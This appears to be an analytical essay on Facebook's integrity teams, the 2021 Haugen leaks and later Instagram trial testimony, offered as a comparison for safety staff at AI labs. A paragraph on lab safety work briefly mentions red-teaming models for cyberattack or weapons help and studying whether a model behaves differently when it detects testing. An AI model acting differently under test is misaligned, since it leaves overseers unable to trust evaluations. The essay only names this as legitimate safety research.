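# Facebook's integrity teams and the Haugen disclosures as a comparison for safety staff at AI labs

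## Facebook's integrity teams, the 2021 disclosures and the question for AI labs

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had integrity teams that measured harms on its platform, such as misinformation, hate speech and election interference, and proposed product changes to reduce them. Executives accepted some proposals and rejected others. Many of the rejections became public because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on one of these teams, copied internal documents and gave them to regulators, Congress and the press in 2021.

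AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also pay people to look for dangers in the product that brings in their revenue. Understanding what happened at Facebook, and why, can help us judge whether the labs are likely to listen to these employees more often than Facebook listened to Haugen's colleagues.

### How Facebook ranks the News Feed and tests changes to it

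The News Feed is the page of posts that a user sees on opening Facebook. It showed posts in chronological order until 2009, according to *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, a Bloomberg News article based on the leaked documents. As users and posts multiplied, the company introduced algorithms to choose the order. Meta still justifies this by saying that most people have more posts waiting than they could look through in one session.

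Ranking sorts posts separately for each user. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, divided it into four elements. The inventory is every post the user could see from friends, groups and the pages they follow. Signals are the data points that may affect the order. The system uses these signals to make predictions, such as how likely the user is to comment on a post or share it with a friend. Each post then gets a relevancy score, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. The Next Web's *Here’s how AI determines what you see on the Facebook News Feed* (2021) relayed Facebook's own example of an invented user called Juan. Since he last logged in, one friend has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, another has posted a video from her morning run, and his favourite page has published an article. The system has to predict which of these Juan most wants to see,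 and do the same for more than 2 billion other people. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, called it an incredibly complex system with many layers.

Somebody at the company still has to decide which predicted actions count towards the score, and how heavily. In a 2023 WBUR radio interview, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer*, Haugen said that before 2018 Facebook treated content as good if it kept people on the site longer. From 2018 it gave priority to posts that people were likely to click on, comment on or reshare, a change it presented as favouring "meaningful social interactions". This is usually called engagement-based ranking. Haugen objects that extreme content draws more clicks, comments and reshares, so it gets the widest distribution.

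Facebook's feed is free to read, and advertisers pay for readers' attention through ads placed among the posts. Senator Amy Klobuchar put this revenue at $51.58 per user for one quarter in the United States and Canada, in an exchange with Haugen in the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the printed record of the 2021 hearing. At that rate, a change that makes people scroll even a fraction of a per cent longer is valuable to the company, but engineers cannot tell from reading the code whether a change will do that.

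Facebook tests changes on live users. In these A/B tests, some users, picked at random, get the new version while the others keep the old one, and analysts compare the two groups on measures such as time spent, comments and reshares. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Haugen told senators that a growth division constantly made tiny adjustments to the product to increase growth. She also said experiments on users had confirmed that people post more when friends like, comment on and reshare their posts.

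Integrity proposals went through the same process. If a team wanted to slow the spread of some type of post, a live test could estimate how much harm the change prevented and would also show how much it reduced engagement. Bloomberg News reported that integrity staff had to explain any potential effect on growth and engagement before they could launch something. Haugen said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had built a flat organisation in which "the metrics make the decision". She added that building a company like that is itself a decision, and that he is responsible for it.

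### How Civic Integrity began and what it did

Civic Integrity, which dealt with elections and political content, is the most important team in this history. Accounts differ on when it began. In a public conversation transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Haugen said Facebook formed the team, or really began to build it up, after the 2016 US presidential election, when people noticed that operators in Macedonia had been spreading false stories on the platform for commercial gain. Bloomberg News dates the team to 2018 and says it grew out of a product group that made election-day reminders and voter resources. According to a former employee who took part in the discussions, Zuckerberg agreed to the new work but at first granted no extra staff, so a small group had to divide its time between the reminders and policing harmful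 political content.

Samidh Chakrabarti founded and led the team. He had come from Google, where he ran its work on civic engagement. mySociety's *Samidh Chakrabarti*, a speaker's biography from his Facebook years, describes his job as enhancing civic engagement, including protecting elections. Tech Policy Press' *Samidh Chakrabarti*, a later biography, describes the same job as protecting a community of 3 billion people from "societal-level harms", including election interference and humanitarian crises. Biographies flatter their subjects, but the change in wording fits the history of a team that started with voter reminders and later worked on ethnic violence.

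Haugen's own projects give a better idea of the daily work. Facebook paid outside journalists to fact-check popular stories, mainly in the United States and Western Europe. In India they might check a couple of hundred stories a month, and most countries had no fact-checkers. Her group had to find out what could be done about political misinformation in places without them. She told WBUR that she worked on how to "turn down the heat" when false stories after an explosion in Sri Lanka put Muslims at risk of violence, and later on misinformation aimed at police in the United States. One early task was to upgrade an inbox through which human rights groups could warn Facebook of emergencies. The company had set it up after a United Nations report on the killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, then let it fall so far out of date that updating it would take six months.

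Haugen distinguished two sorts of remedy available to teams like hers. "Hard interventions" take a post or a user off the platform, while "soft interventions" leave everything up and make the platform less prone to sudden spread, such as by asking people to open a link before they reshare it. The case for changing the ranking itself, instead of only demoting bad posts one at a time, rests on arithmetic in an internal report from October 2019. As Bloomberg News summarised it, the algorithms amplified some posts hundreds of times over, so even a 90 per cent demotion made little difference. A post boosted 300-fold and then demoted by 90 per cent would still travel 30 times as far as it would have without the boost. The report also expressed concern that the feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams whose code worked against each other's.

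Members of Civic Integrity also took an informal oath to put the public's interest before the company's, former employees told the magazine TIME. The oath had no legal force, and it is hard to say how much it changed anyone's behaviour, but it made explicit a conflict that usually goes unstated in corporate safety jobs. The idea outlived the team. The Integrity Institute, an organisation for people in this line of work, requires every member to affirm an oath that includes the instruction to put the public interest first, according to its *Mission & Vision*.

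Reporters give different sizes for the Civic Integrity team. Morris (2021), in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company’s worst nightmare*, gives 200 people for the team that recruited Haugen in 2019, while Riley (2021), in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*, gives 300 for the team that Facebook disbanded in December 2020. The team may have grown in between, though neither reporter says so. It was one group among many, since Facebook told Riley that more than 40 teams had spent over two years preparing for the 2020 election.

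### Haugen's career and the dates of the leak

Haugen trained as an electrical and computer engineer at Olin College and took an MBA at Harvard. From 2006 she worked on search and recommendation products at Google, Pinterest and Yelp, so she already knew ranking systems well when she encountered Facebook's. When a Facebook recruiter contacted her in 2018, she replied that misinformation was the only thing she would work on there. A close friend had come to believe conspiracy theories he found online, and she wanted to do something about it.

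Haugen joined in June 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation. Her assigned mentor told her almost immediately that her team should not exist, because it had no way to measure whether it was succeeding. The criticism had some merit, since Facebook counted content as false only if an outside fact-checker had said so, and her team was responsible only for material that no fact-checker had seen. She told WBUR that within a couple of months she had concluded she could not do the job Facebook had hired her to do.

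Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity in early December 2020, a month after the presidential election, and moved its members to other teams. The company said this would spread their experience more widely, but Haugen called the move a betrayal. She says she was first in contact with Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on the day of the dissolution. She stayed at Facebook for some months, toward the end in a counter-espionage group that could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. She left in May 2021, after learning that the company's rules did not let her work from Puerto Rico, where she had moved for her health. She took copies of internal documents, which WBUR puts at 22,000 pages.

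The Journal began its Facebook Files series in September 2021. On 5 October Haugen told a Senate Commerce subcommittee that Facebook had "consistently" resolved conflicts between its profits and public safety in favour of profits. Later that month a consortium of news organisations published its own stories, based on redacted copies of the documents her lawyers had given Congress. Riley's article for Bloomberg appeared on 22 October, and the main release, called the Facebook Papers, followed on 25 October.

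In a post after the hearing, Zuckerberg rejected Haugen's account of the company. He asked why Facebook would have created an industry-leading research programme if it wanted to ignore research, and why it would employ more people to fight harmful content than any other company in the field. Haugen answers the second point by saying that Facebook also had by far the largest network to look after. His first point deserves more weight than she gives it, because a company that wanted only to stay ignorant would not have produced the documents she copied. But it shows only that Facebook funded the research, and her charge is about what executives did with the results.

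### Safety staff at AI labs, and why they look at Facebook

Safety staff at an AI lab work to find, measure or reduce the risks of its models. Before a release, some try to get the new model to help with a cyberattack or with making a weapon, and record how far it gets. Others train the model to refuse such requests, build the filters and monitoring around it, or study whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Their findings inform the decision to release the model to users, and they may ask for a delay, a restriction or another safeguard. Like Facebook's integrity staff, they usually advise on that decision rather than make it.

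People who think AI is dangerous commonly justify taking safety jobs at AI labs with the theory of inside influence, which holds that safety-minded people reduce risk by working at the labs and shaping their decisions. On this view, if they stay away, the lab builds the model anyway and leaves the testing to people who care less. The theory holds only if the lab decides some things differently because these people are there, and if the difference outweighs whatever their work adds to the lab's speed or its reputation for being careful.

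Facebook's staff reasoned in much the same way. The Week's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen wasn't the only frustrated Facebook employee* repeats a Washington Post quote from a person familiar with the integrity unit. This person said they weren't a fan of the company when they joined, but believed they could improve it instead of shouting about its faults. Over time, they became disillusioned with its leaders. Haugen said that each person who quits leaves one less good person working on the problem, but that staying means working with too few resources and burning out, as she saw colleagues do "over and over again". She dealt with this dilemma by seeking help from the public.

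Facebook is about the closest precedent available to a researcher with a job offer from an AI lab. She cannot observe how the lab will treat her objections two years from now, and what it tells her during recruitment is weak evidence. In Facebook's case, outsiders can read some of what staff proposed and how executives replied. A legislator or customer deciding how far to trust a lab's safety team is in a similar position, but without the chance to see the lab from the inside.

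Using Facebook to predict how an AI lab will behave relies on a comparison class, the set of past cases from which one estimates what will happen in a new case. An insurer does this when it prices a young driver's policy from the accidents of other young drivers. The estimate can depend heavily on which set is chosen, as the 2021 hearing shows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had sued the tobacco industry as attorney general of Connecticut, likened Facebook to cigarette makers that hid their own research. Someone who put AI labs in that class would expect concealment, with little for an insider to do except leak. Someone who started from industries where engineers can stop a product from being used would expect something else. Facebook is also only one company, and the same few executives made its important decisions. Ten rejected proposals there are therefore much weaker evidence about a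 different company than one rejected proposal at each of ten firms.

That is a reason to separate two questions that people tend to conflate when they argue about Facebook: how often the company overruled its integrity staff, and which features of the company caused it to do so. Counting requires a narrow definition of "overruled": a proposal or objection reached someone with authority, and that person rejected, weakened or shelved it, on record. A fair count also has to include the proposals that succeeded, which are less likely to appear in a whistleblower's files.

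Even a perfect count would be of little use for understanding an AI lab unless we knew why Facebook rejected the safety proposals. Haugen told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg held over 55 per cent of the voting shares. If his personal control explains the rejections, the lesson applies only to labs where one person has comparable power. If Facebook rejected proposals because live tests measured how much engagement each one would lose, then it matters whether labs judge their models by similar numbers.

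A count of overruled proposals would also miss some of the evidence about causes. Haugen said that a data scientist might drop an idea for a long-term improvement because it would show no effect within three to six months. No executive would then have to refuse it. The count would also treat a fix as a win for the staff even if it was later undone. Haugen said that new growth projects regularly undid fixes that integrity teams had fought hard to get, and that Facebook kept the people responsible for growth apart from those who worked on harms.

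## Product decisions on which integrity staff were overruled

Facebook had evidence that its own software was leading people to extremists before it had integrity teams. In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist on its research staff, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups on the platform. According to her presentation, 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools, mostly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported these figures in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Other employees told them the problem went beyond Germany. Facebook would not tell them how it had responded.

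Facebook kept promoting groups. In 2019 it redesigned its main product around them, and Zuckerberg called them the new "heart of the app", according to *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021). The company clamped down on groups after its researchers found that American groups had helped spread calls for violence following the 2020 election. In October 2021 it told staff, in a memo published as *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that it would permanently stop recommending civic, political and new groups. Lee's presentation doesn't count as a case of staff being overruled, because no public document shows her proposing a remedy that was then refused. The cases below do include such a proposal.

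### The polarisation proposals of 2017 and 2018

Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, backed a large effort in 2017 and 2018 to find out whether the platform was dividing people. A task force called Common Ground and the new integrity teams each did some of the work. One slide from 2018 included the warning that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness".

Common Ground's staff wanted to reduce the vilification of opponents, and decided early on not to try to change anyone's beliefs or stop people from arguing. If two members of a parenting group fell out over vaccines, for example, the moderators could set up a temporary subgroup for the argument or limit how often people posted about it. The team also considered recommending a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. It warned in mid-2018 that such changes might lower engagement,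 described some of them as "antigrowth", and said Facebook would have to "take a moral stance". Zuckerberg and other senior executives largely shelved the research. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, had called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people familiar with his comments. Facebook later disbanded the team.

A proposal called Sparing Sharing got further. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, took over the News Feed integrity team in January 2017 and soon began to worry about hyperactive users. Facebook's ranking learned from likes, shares and comments, so someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence than someone who interacted with 15. The hyperactive accounts were also much more partisan than average. Some were on the platform for 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Uribe's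 team wanted to reduce the spread of posts these accounts disproportionately favoured. This would give users in the political middle more influence, and Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against spam and Russian-style manipulation.

Kaplan and other executives objected that the proposal would be unfair to people who were simply enthusiastic. People familiar with the discussion said Kaplan asked about a hypothetical Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to promote their cookies. Kaplan told the Journal that he didn't remember the example, but that he had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting. He told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80 per cent, and asked them not to bring him something like that again. If the full version would have halved a post's reach, the weakened version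 might have reduced it by about a tenth.

Kaplan had a point, because a rule based only on how active a post's fans are cannot distinguish a troll farm from a scout troop. But Zuckerberg's compromise was a weaker rule that still penalised the scouts, though less, and did less about the bots. Uribe left within the year, frustrated by what he saw as executives' narrow focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics. He said the change hurt conservatives more in the United States but had the opposite effect in other countries. Even the weaker rule may not have lasted. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists an internal document called "Depreciating Sparing Sharing", presumably a slip for "deprecating", the engineers' word for retiring a feature.

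The day after the Journal's story, Rosen (2020) replied for Facebook in *Investments to Fight Polarization*. He wrote that the reporters had taken "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed, including reductions in clickbait and restrictions on which groups Facebook recommends. A correction to The Wall Street Journal's podcast on the story, *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), withdrew the suggestion that executives had taken no steps against polarisation. But Rosen did not deny that Facebook had turned down or weakened the proposals described in the article.

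### How the 2018 ranking score rewarded quarrels

Zuckerberg presented the January 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in the documents Haugen copied. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, nobody at the company had worked out why, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

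Facebook's solution was a point score. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The example below applies the score, without the multipliers, to two invented posts, a photo of a new puppy and a furious complaint about a parking scheme.

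| Action | Points each | Puppy photo | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 300 likes = 300 | 40 likes = 40 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 hearts = 100 | 60 angry faces = 300 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | none | 10 reshares = 50 |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 4 comments = 120 | 50 comments = 1,500 |
| Substantial reshare | 30 | none | 15 reshares = 450 |
| **Total** | | **520 points from 324 actions** | **2,340 points from 175 actions** |

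The complaint drew about half as many responses as the puppy post but scored four and a half times as many points. Two neighbours who traded ten long insults each would add 600 points, more than the puppy post's total. Comments counted the same whether they agreed with a post or denounced it. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave reactions five times the value of a like because choosing an emoji took an extra step and signalled a stronger emotional impression. A staff member asked whether this would favour controversial posts, an objection the integrity teams later pressed with some success.

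The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained in an email that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and that the party's social media team blamed the new algorithm.

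Neither Peretti nor the parties are ideal sources, since his traffic had dropped and a political party has a motive to blame Facebook for its own negativity. But Facebook's researchers reached a similar conclusion from the company's data. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new score rewarded heavily.

Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of ranking, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that this was why Facebook had an integrity team. In its October 2021 memo, the company argued that one platform's ranking cannot explain polarisation in a whole society, and that polarisation in the United States began decades earlier. That may well be right, but the data scientists had made a narrower claim. They had said that the score gave publishers and parties a reason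 to post angrier material, and they had proposals for changing it.

### Deep reshares and the limits of demotion

Facebook usually dealt with a bad post by demoting it, but according to the October 2019 report, even a 90 per cent demotion did little to the most amplified posts. A demotion of that size cancels a tenfold boost, while a 300-fold boost would take 99.7 per cent. Demotion also requires software that recognises the post as harmful, which Facebook did not have for many languages.

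A data scientist had already proposed a way to avoid both problems in April 2019, by reducing the spread of "deep reshares", reshared posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Facebook would have ranked these posts lower in those people's feeds without trying to judge whether they were true. He argued that harmful posts often went viral before the company could catch them, and that political operatives and publishers were relying more on sensationalism because the 2018 algorithm favoured reshares.

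According to Bloomberg News, the team estimated that limiting distant reshares could significantly reduce misinformation. Haugen said Facebook refused because the change would have left less content on the platform, and she called reshares "a crutch that Facebook isn't willing to give up". She named no executive who made the decision. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company did demote distant reshares in rare cases, but used the measure sparingly because it also affected harmless posts.

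Facebook's own papers support part of each account. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated plan by a team working on violence in unstable countries, reported that the company had launched the demotion in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it effective against inflammatory content. The team considered such rules easier to defend than judgements about individual posts, because they change how content spreads and don't judge opinions. So Facebook knew that the measure worked and was prepared to accept the damage to harmless posts where it feared violence. When it refused to do the same elsewhere, it was choosing how much ordinary resharing to give up to reduce misinformation.

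### Downstream MSI and Zuckerberg's answer in April 2020

Facebook's data scientists then turned to a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI. Besides predicting what each user would do with a post, the system predicted whether people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it, and boosted the post if they were likely to. For example, if Carla was likely to reshare a false story about a vaccine without comment, which is worth five points, and her relatives were then likely to argue about it for days, downstream MSI would move the story up her feed because of the expected argument.

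Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. This was a success for the staff, but it depended on software that could recognise civic posts, and any political rumour the software missed kept its boost. The team behind the experiment plan warned that the software had poor coverage in many of the countries most at risk of violence.

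Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took a set of proposals to Zuckerberg. One would have extended the change beyond civic and health posts and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making adjustments. In April 2020 she wrote to her colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad" with the change. He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

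This is the clearest refusal in the documents, because a named manager recorded it at the time and Zuckerberg had tied his condition to a specific metric, MSI. The condition was strange because the proposal removed a boost for posts likely to attract comments and reshares, both of which MSI counted. A fix that worked would therefore tend to lower the score Zuckerberg used to judge it. It could pass only if people made up the lost interactions elsewhere, or if the loss was too small to be "material", a word Stepanov's memo left undefined.

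The experiment plan shows what the testing he allowed might have looked like. Staff would spend a month comparing three changes in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. The changes were slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares, demoting deep reshares, and removing downstream MSI for every kind of post. Three per cent of users would get one of the changes, and one per cent would be a control group. The team planned to count inflammatory posts and misinformation, and to measure the effect on MSI and on how often people opened the app.

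In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom told the Journal that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. The tests were related to what Stepanov had asked for, but they covered only political content.

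After the Capitol riot of January 2021, Meta spent 18 months trying to play down politics, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced by Election Law Blog, though it stopped short of ending all recommendations of political content. Usage fell, and the company decided to accept the loss, according to Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. This suggests that Facebook did not always put engagement first. But integrity staff had been making the case for such changes since 2019, and the company accepted the loss after a riot and heavy public criticism.

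Zuckerberg rejected another proposal in April 2020, apparently at the same briefing, though this time engagement does not seem to have been the reason. Staff had noticed that some pages built large audiences by copying posts that had already gone viral elsewhere, a practice they called "manufactured virality", and then used those audiences to spread falsehoods or scams. According to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*, such pages accounted for 64 per cent of the views of misinformation on pages but only 19 per cent of all page views. Misinformation therefore made up between seven and eight times as large a share of their views as of other pages' views. The team proposed ranking these pages lower and told Zuckerberg that this would not reduce logins or likes, though some researchers thought MSI might fall.

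After the meeting the staff wrote that, because of Zuckerberg's feedback, they were "deprioritizing" the work in favour of projects with "a clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said researchers had pursued the idea, had found no significant effect in initial results, and were free to continue. Zuckerberg approved several of the staff's other suggestions at that meeting. The staff had said the effect needed more research, so this may have been an ordinary decision about how to assign staff. Pages of this kind were still among the most popular on Facebook in August 2021, by the company's own count.

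### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

The best evidence that Facebook weakened a safety change because of a metric comes from November 2020. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that the posts with the largest audiences were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how the engineers and data scientists responded.

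Integrity staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. In early tests people saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook counts each opening as a "session", a figure executives watch closely. In an internal summary the team wrote that the results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The next version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved that version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

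No executive is reported to have refused the stronger version. The team saw the number and weakened the change itself, so whether they were overruled depends on how much weight one gives to the fact that everyone knew their bosses cared about the metric. Something similar happened with a test that turned off autoplay videos. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) reports that the researcher thought turning off autoplay worldwide might be good for users' wellbeing, but would be "difficult" because MSI would drop and long sessions would be lost.

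Sessions are worth considering because a drop may mean the feed has lost something people valued. For example, people may call a post bad for the world because it reports a famine, yet visit less often once such posts disappear. The team's summary does not mention this concern. Osborne told the New York Times that Facebook never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its impact on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. Neither statement contradicts the team's own account of why it changed course.

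The same newspaper article described a proposal to notify people who had interacted with false news and another to demote posts that attract floods of hateful comments. People familiar with the discussions said that policy executives vetoed the first and restricted the second to groups because both would have mainly affected the political right. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied this, saying that the notifications had worked less well than hoped and that demoting the posts would punish publishers for what their followers wrote. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin found an internal post from August 2019 saying that an update favouring high-quality news was similarly rejected over fears of being accused of "perceived anti-conservative bias". In these cases, evidence that a change would not reduce engagement would not have been enough to get it approved.

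A researcher on the integrity team expressed the same frustration in a resignation letter in August 2020, a few months before the "bad for the world" results came out. The letter complained that "promising interventions" had been "prematurely stifled or severely constrained by key decision makers", according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. This is one unhappy person's summary, but it fits the cases above fairly well.

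### The default setting for Instagram's break reminder

The most recent case concerns Instagram, which Meta also owns, and comes from testimony under oath. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing its platforms to hook children. Meta denied this. Much of the evidence concerned Take a Break, a feature introduced in December 2021 that reminds people to stop scrolling after a set time. At first, teenagers had to find the setting and turn it on.

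Hardly any teenagers used Instagram's opt-in features against excessive use. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, testified that about two in every 1,000 teenage users took them up each week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) gives a figure of 1.8 per cent of teenagers, from an internal document, but does not explain how Meta counted use. Meta had projected that 99 per cent of teenagers would not opt in, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

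Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, who could still switch it off. They did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, Associated Press). Core metrics here are the measures of how long and how often people use the product. He described widespread fear that a default would cause large declines in these measures, which several layers of managers would have to report upwards and explain. News reports of his testimony name no executive who made the decision. He soon left the company.

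Safety and engagement conflicted even more directly here than in the News Feed. A ranking change could remove falsehoods without reducing how much people scroll, but a reminder to stop using Instagram works only if people stop. Any team that had to protect usage would reject an effective reminder but could accept one that nobody turned on.

Arturo Béjar, the states' first witness, made a similar argument in stronger terms. He was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned as an outside contractor from 2019 to 2021 to study the wellbeing of teenagers on Instagram. He called Take a Break "designed to fail", because it was off by default and easy to ignore. He compared Meta's optional safety settings more generally to having to "turn on the air bag every time you get into the car", according to KERA News' *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against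 Meta*. He blamed the chief executive's priorities, saying "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months", according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026).

Under cross-examination, Béjar agreed that Meta employs hundreds of people on safety, many of them well qualified, and that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period there. He had also left before Volichenko's team made its proposal. His testimony is therefore useful on Meta's culture and on how people use settings, but Volichenko is the better witness on this refusal. One of Béjar's two criticisms also weakens the other, because if teenagers can dismiss the reminder with a tap, turning it on by default might not have helped them much. But then Instagram's managers had little reason to fear a large fall in usage.

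Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, responded for Meta in testimony reported by The Jerusalem Post (2026). He said that "most teens didn't want" the reminder, but "we decided to push forward with it anyway." He acknowledged that it had helped less than Instagram had hoped and said he wished the company had fixed it sooner. Meta made the reminder the default for teenagers in September 2024, and Mosseri argued that this made the early figures "entirely moot". A lawyer for Colorado pointed out that the states had already sued by then.

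Low uptake is weak evidence that teenagers didn't want the feature, because most people leave most settings as they find them. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that the company knew fewer people would use an optional reminder. Instagram's public statements also didn't help parents understand how rarely teenagers used it. When the feature came out, Mosseri wrote that in early tests more than 90 per cent of the teenagers who turned it on had kept it on. But if 20 teenagers in 1,000 turn on a reminder and 90 per cent of them keep it, only 18 in 1,000 have one. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used the feature.

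### The cases side by side

| Proposal | Expected cost | Who refused or weakened it | Reason given | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Ground's changes to groups, 2018 | Lower engagement | Zuckerberg and other senior executives | "Paternalistic" (Kaplan) | Facebook disbanded the team |
| Sparing Sharing, 2017 | Less reach for posts that hyperactive users favour | Zuckerberg, after Kaplan objected | Unfair to enthusiastic users | Launched at a fifth of the proposed weight |
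| Demoting deep reshares, April 2019 | Less content in circulation | Nobody named | Haugen: the loss of content. Facebook: harm to benign posts | Used in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
| Removing downstream MSI for all posts, April 2020 | Lower MSI | Zuckerberg | No launch with a "material tradeoff" in MSI | Related tests on political posts expanded in August 2021 |
| Demoting "manufactured virality" pages, April 2020 | Little, though possibly some MSI | Staff, after Zuckerberg's feedback | Other projects had a clearer effect | Such pages still popular in August 2021 |
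| Demoting "bad for the world" posts, 2020 | Fewer sessions | The team itself, after seeing the results | The fall in sessions | Facebook approved a weaker version |
| Break reminder on by default, 2022–23 | Lower usage | Nobody named | "Tradeoff to core metrics" | Default for teenagers from September 2024 |

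## Decisions on which staff prevailed, and how far the record can be trusted

Integrity staff also won some arguments at Facebook, including one about the 2018 point score. Most of the wins came late, covered only part of what staff had asked for, or lasted only a few weeks.

### The weight of the angry reaction

Under the 2018 score, an angry face and a heart were each worth five likes. The Washington Post's October 2021 report put the angry face in its headline, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook had given all the new emoji the same weight. The objection helps explain why the problem took so long to fix, since staff had to persuade colleagues, some of whom were reluctant, to rank some emotions below others.

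Facebook reduced the angry emoji's weight in steps, first from five likes to four in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A proposal that year to cut the value of emoji fell through at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. An employee explained that "the voice of caution won out" over the idea of treating emotions differently. In 2020 Facebook cut all the emoji to one and a half likes. That September, almost three years after an employee first asked whether the formula would favour controversy, it set the angry face to zero. Reactions such as "love" kept some extra weight, according to Platformer's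 *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*.

After the last cut, which followed years of argument among staff, data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to one of the documents Nieman Lab describes, people were as active on Facebook as before.

The change was small, though. In the parking complaint example, 60 angry faces supplied 300 of the post's 2,340 points. Without them, the post would still have 2,040, almost four times the puppy photo's total, because most of its points came from comments. But like the demotion of deep reshares, the new weight worked even on posts that software had not recognised as harmful.

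### The emergency measures of 2020

Staff got much more in the months around the November 2020 election, though most of it was temporary. The fullest account is a leaked draft memo by investigators for the January 6th Select Committee (2023), the House committee that examined the attack on the Capitol. The committee left most of this material out of its final report. The investigators were critical of Facebook, but they had company documents and interviewed several of the people involved.

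In August 2020 staff warned Rosen that harmful political groups were growing faster than the company's systems could handle, and asked for a team to watch fast-growing groups. Rosen agreed that the problem was serious. The integrity organisation set up a task force and built a tool that flagged risky groups for human review. By December these reviews had led Facebook to remove 400 groups whose posts had drawn more than a billion views.

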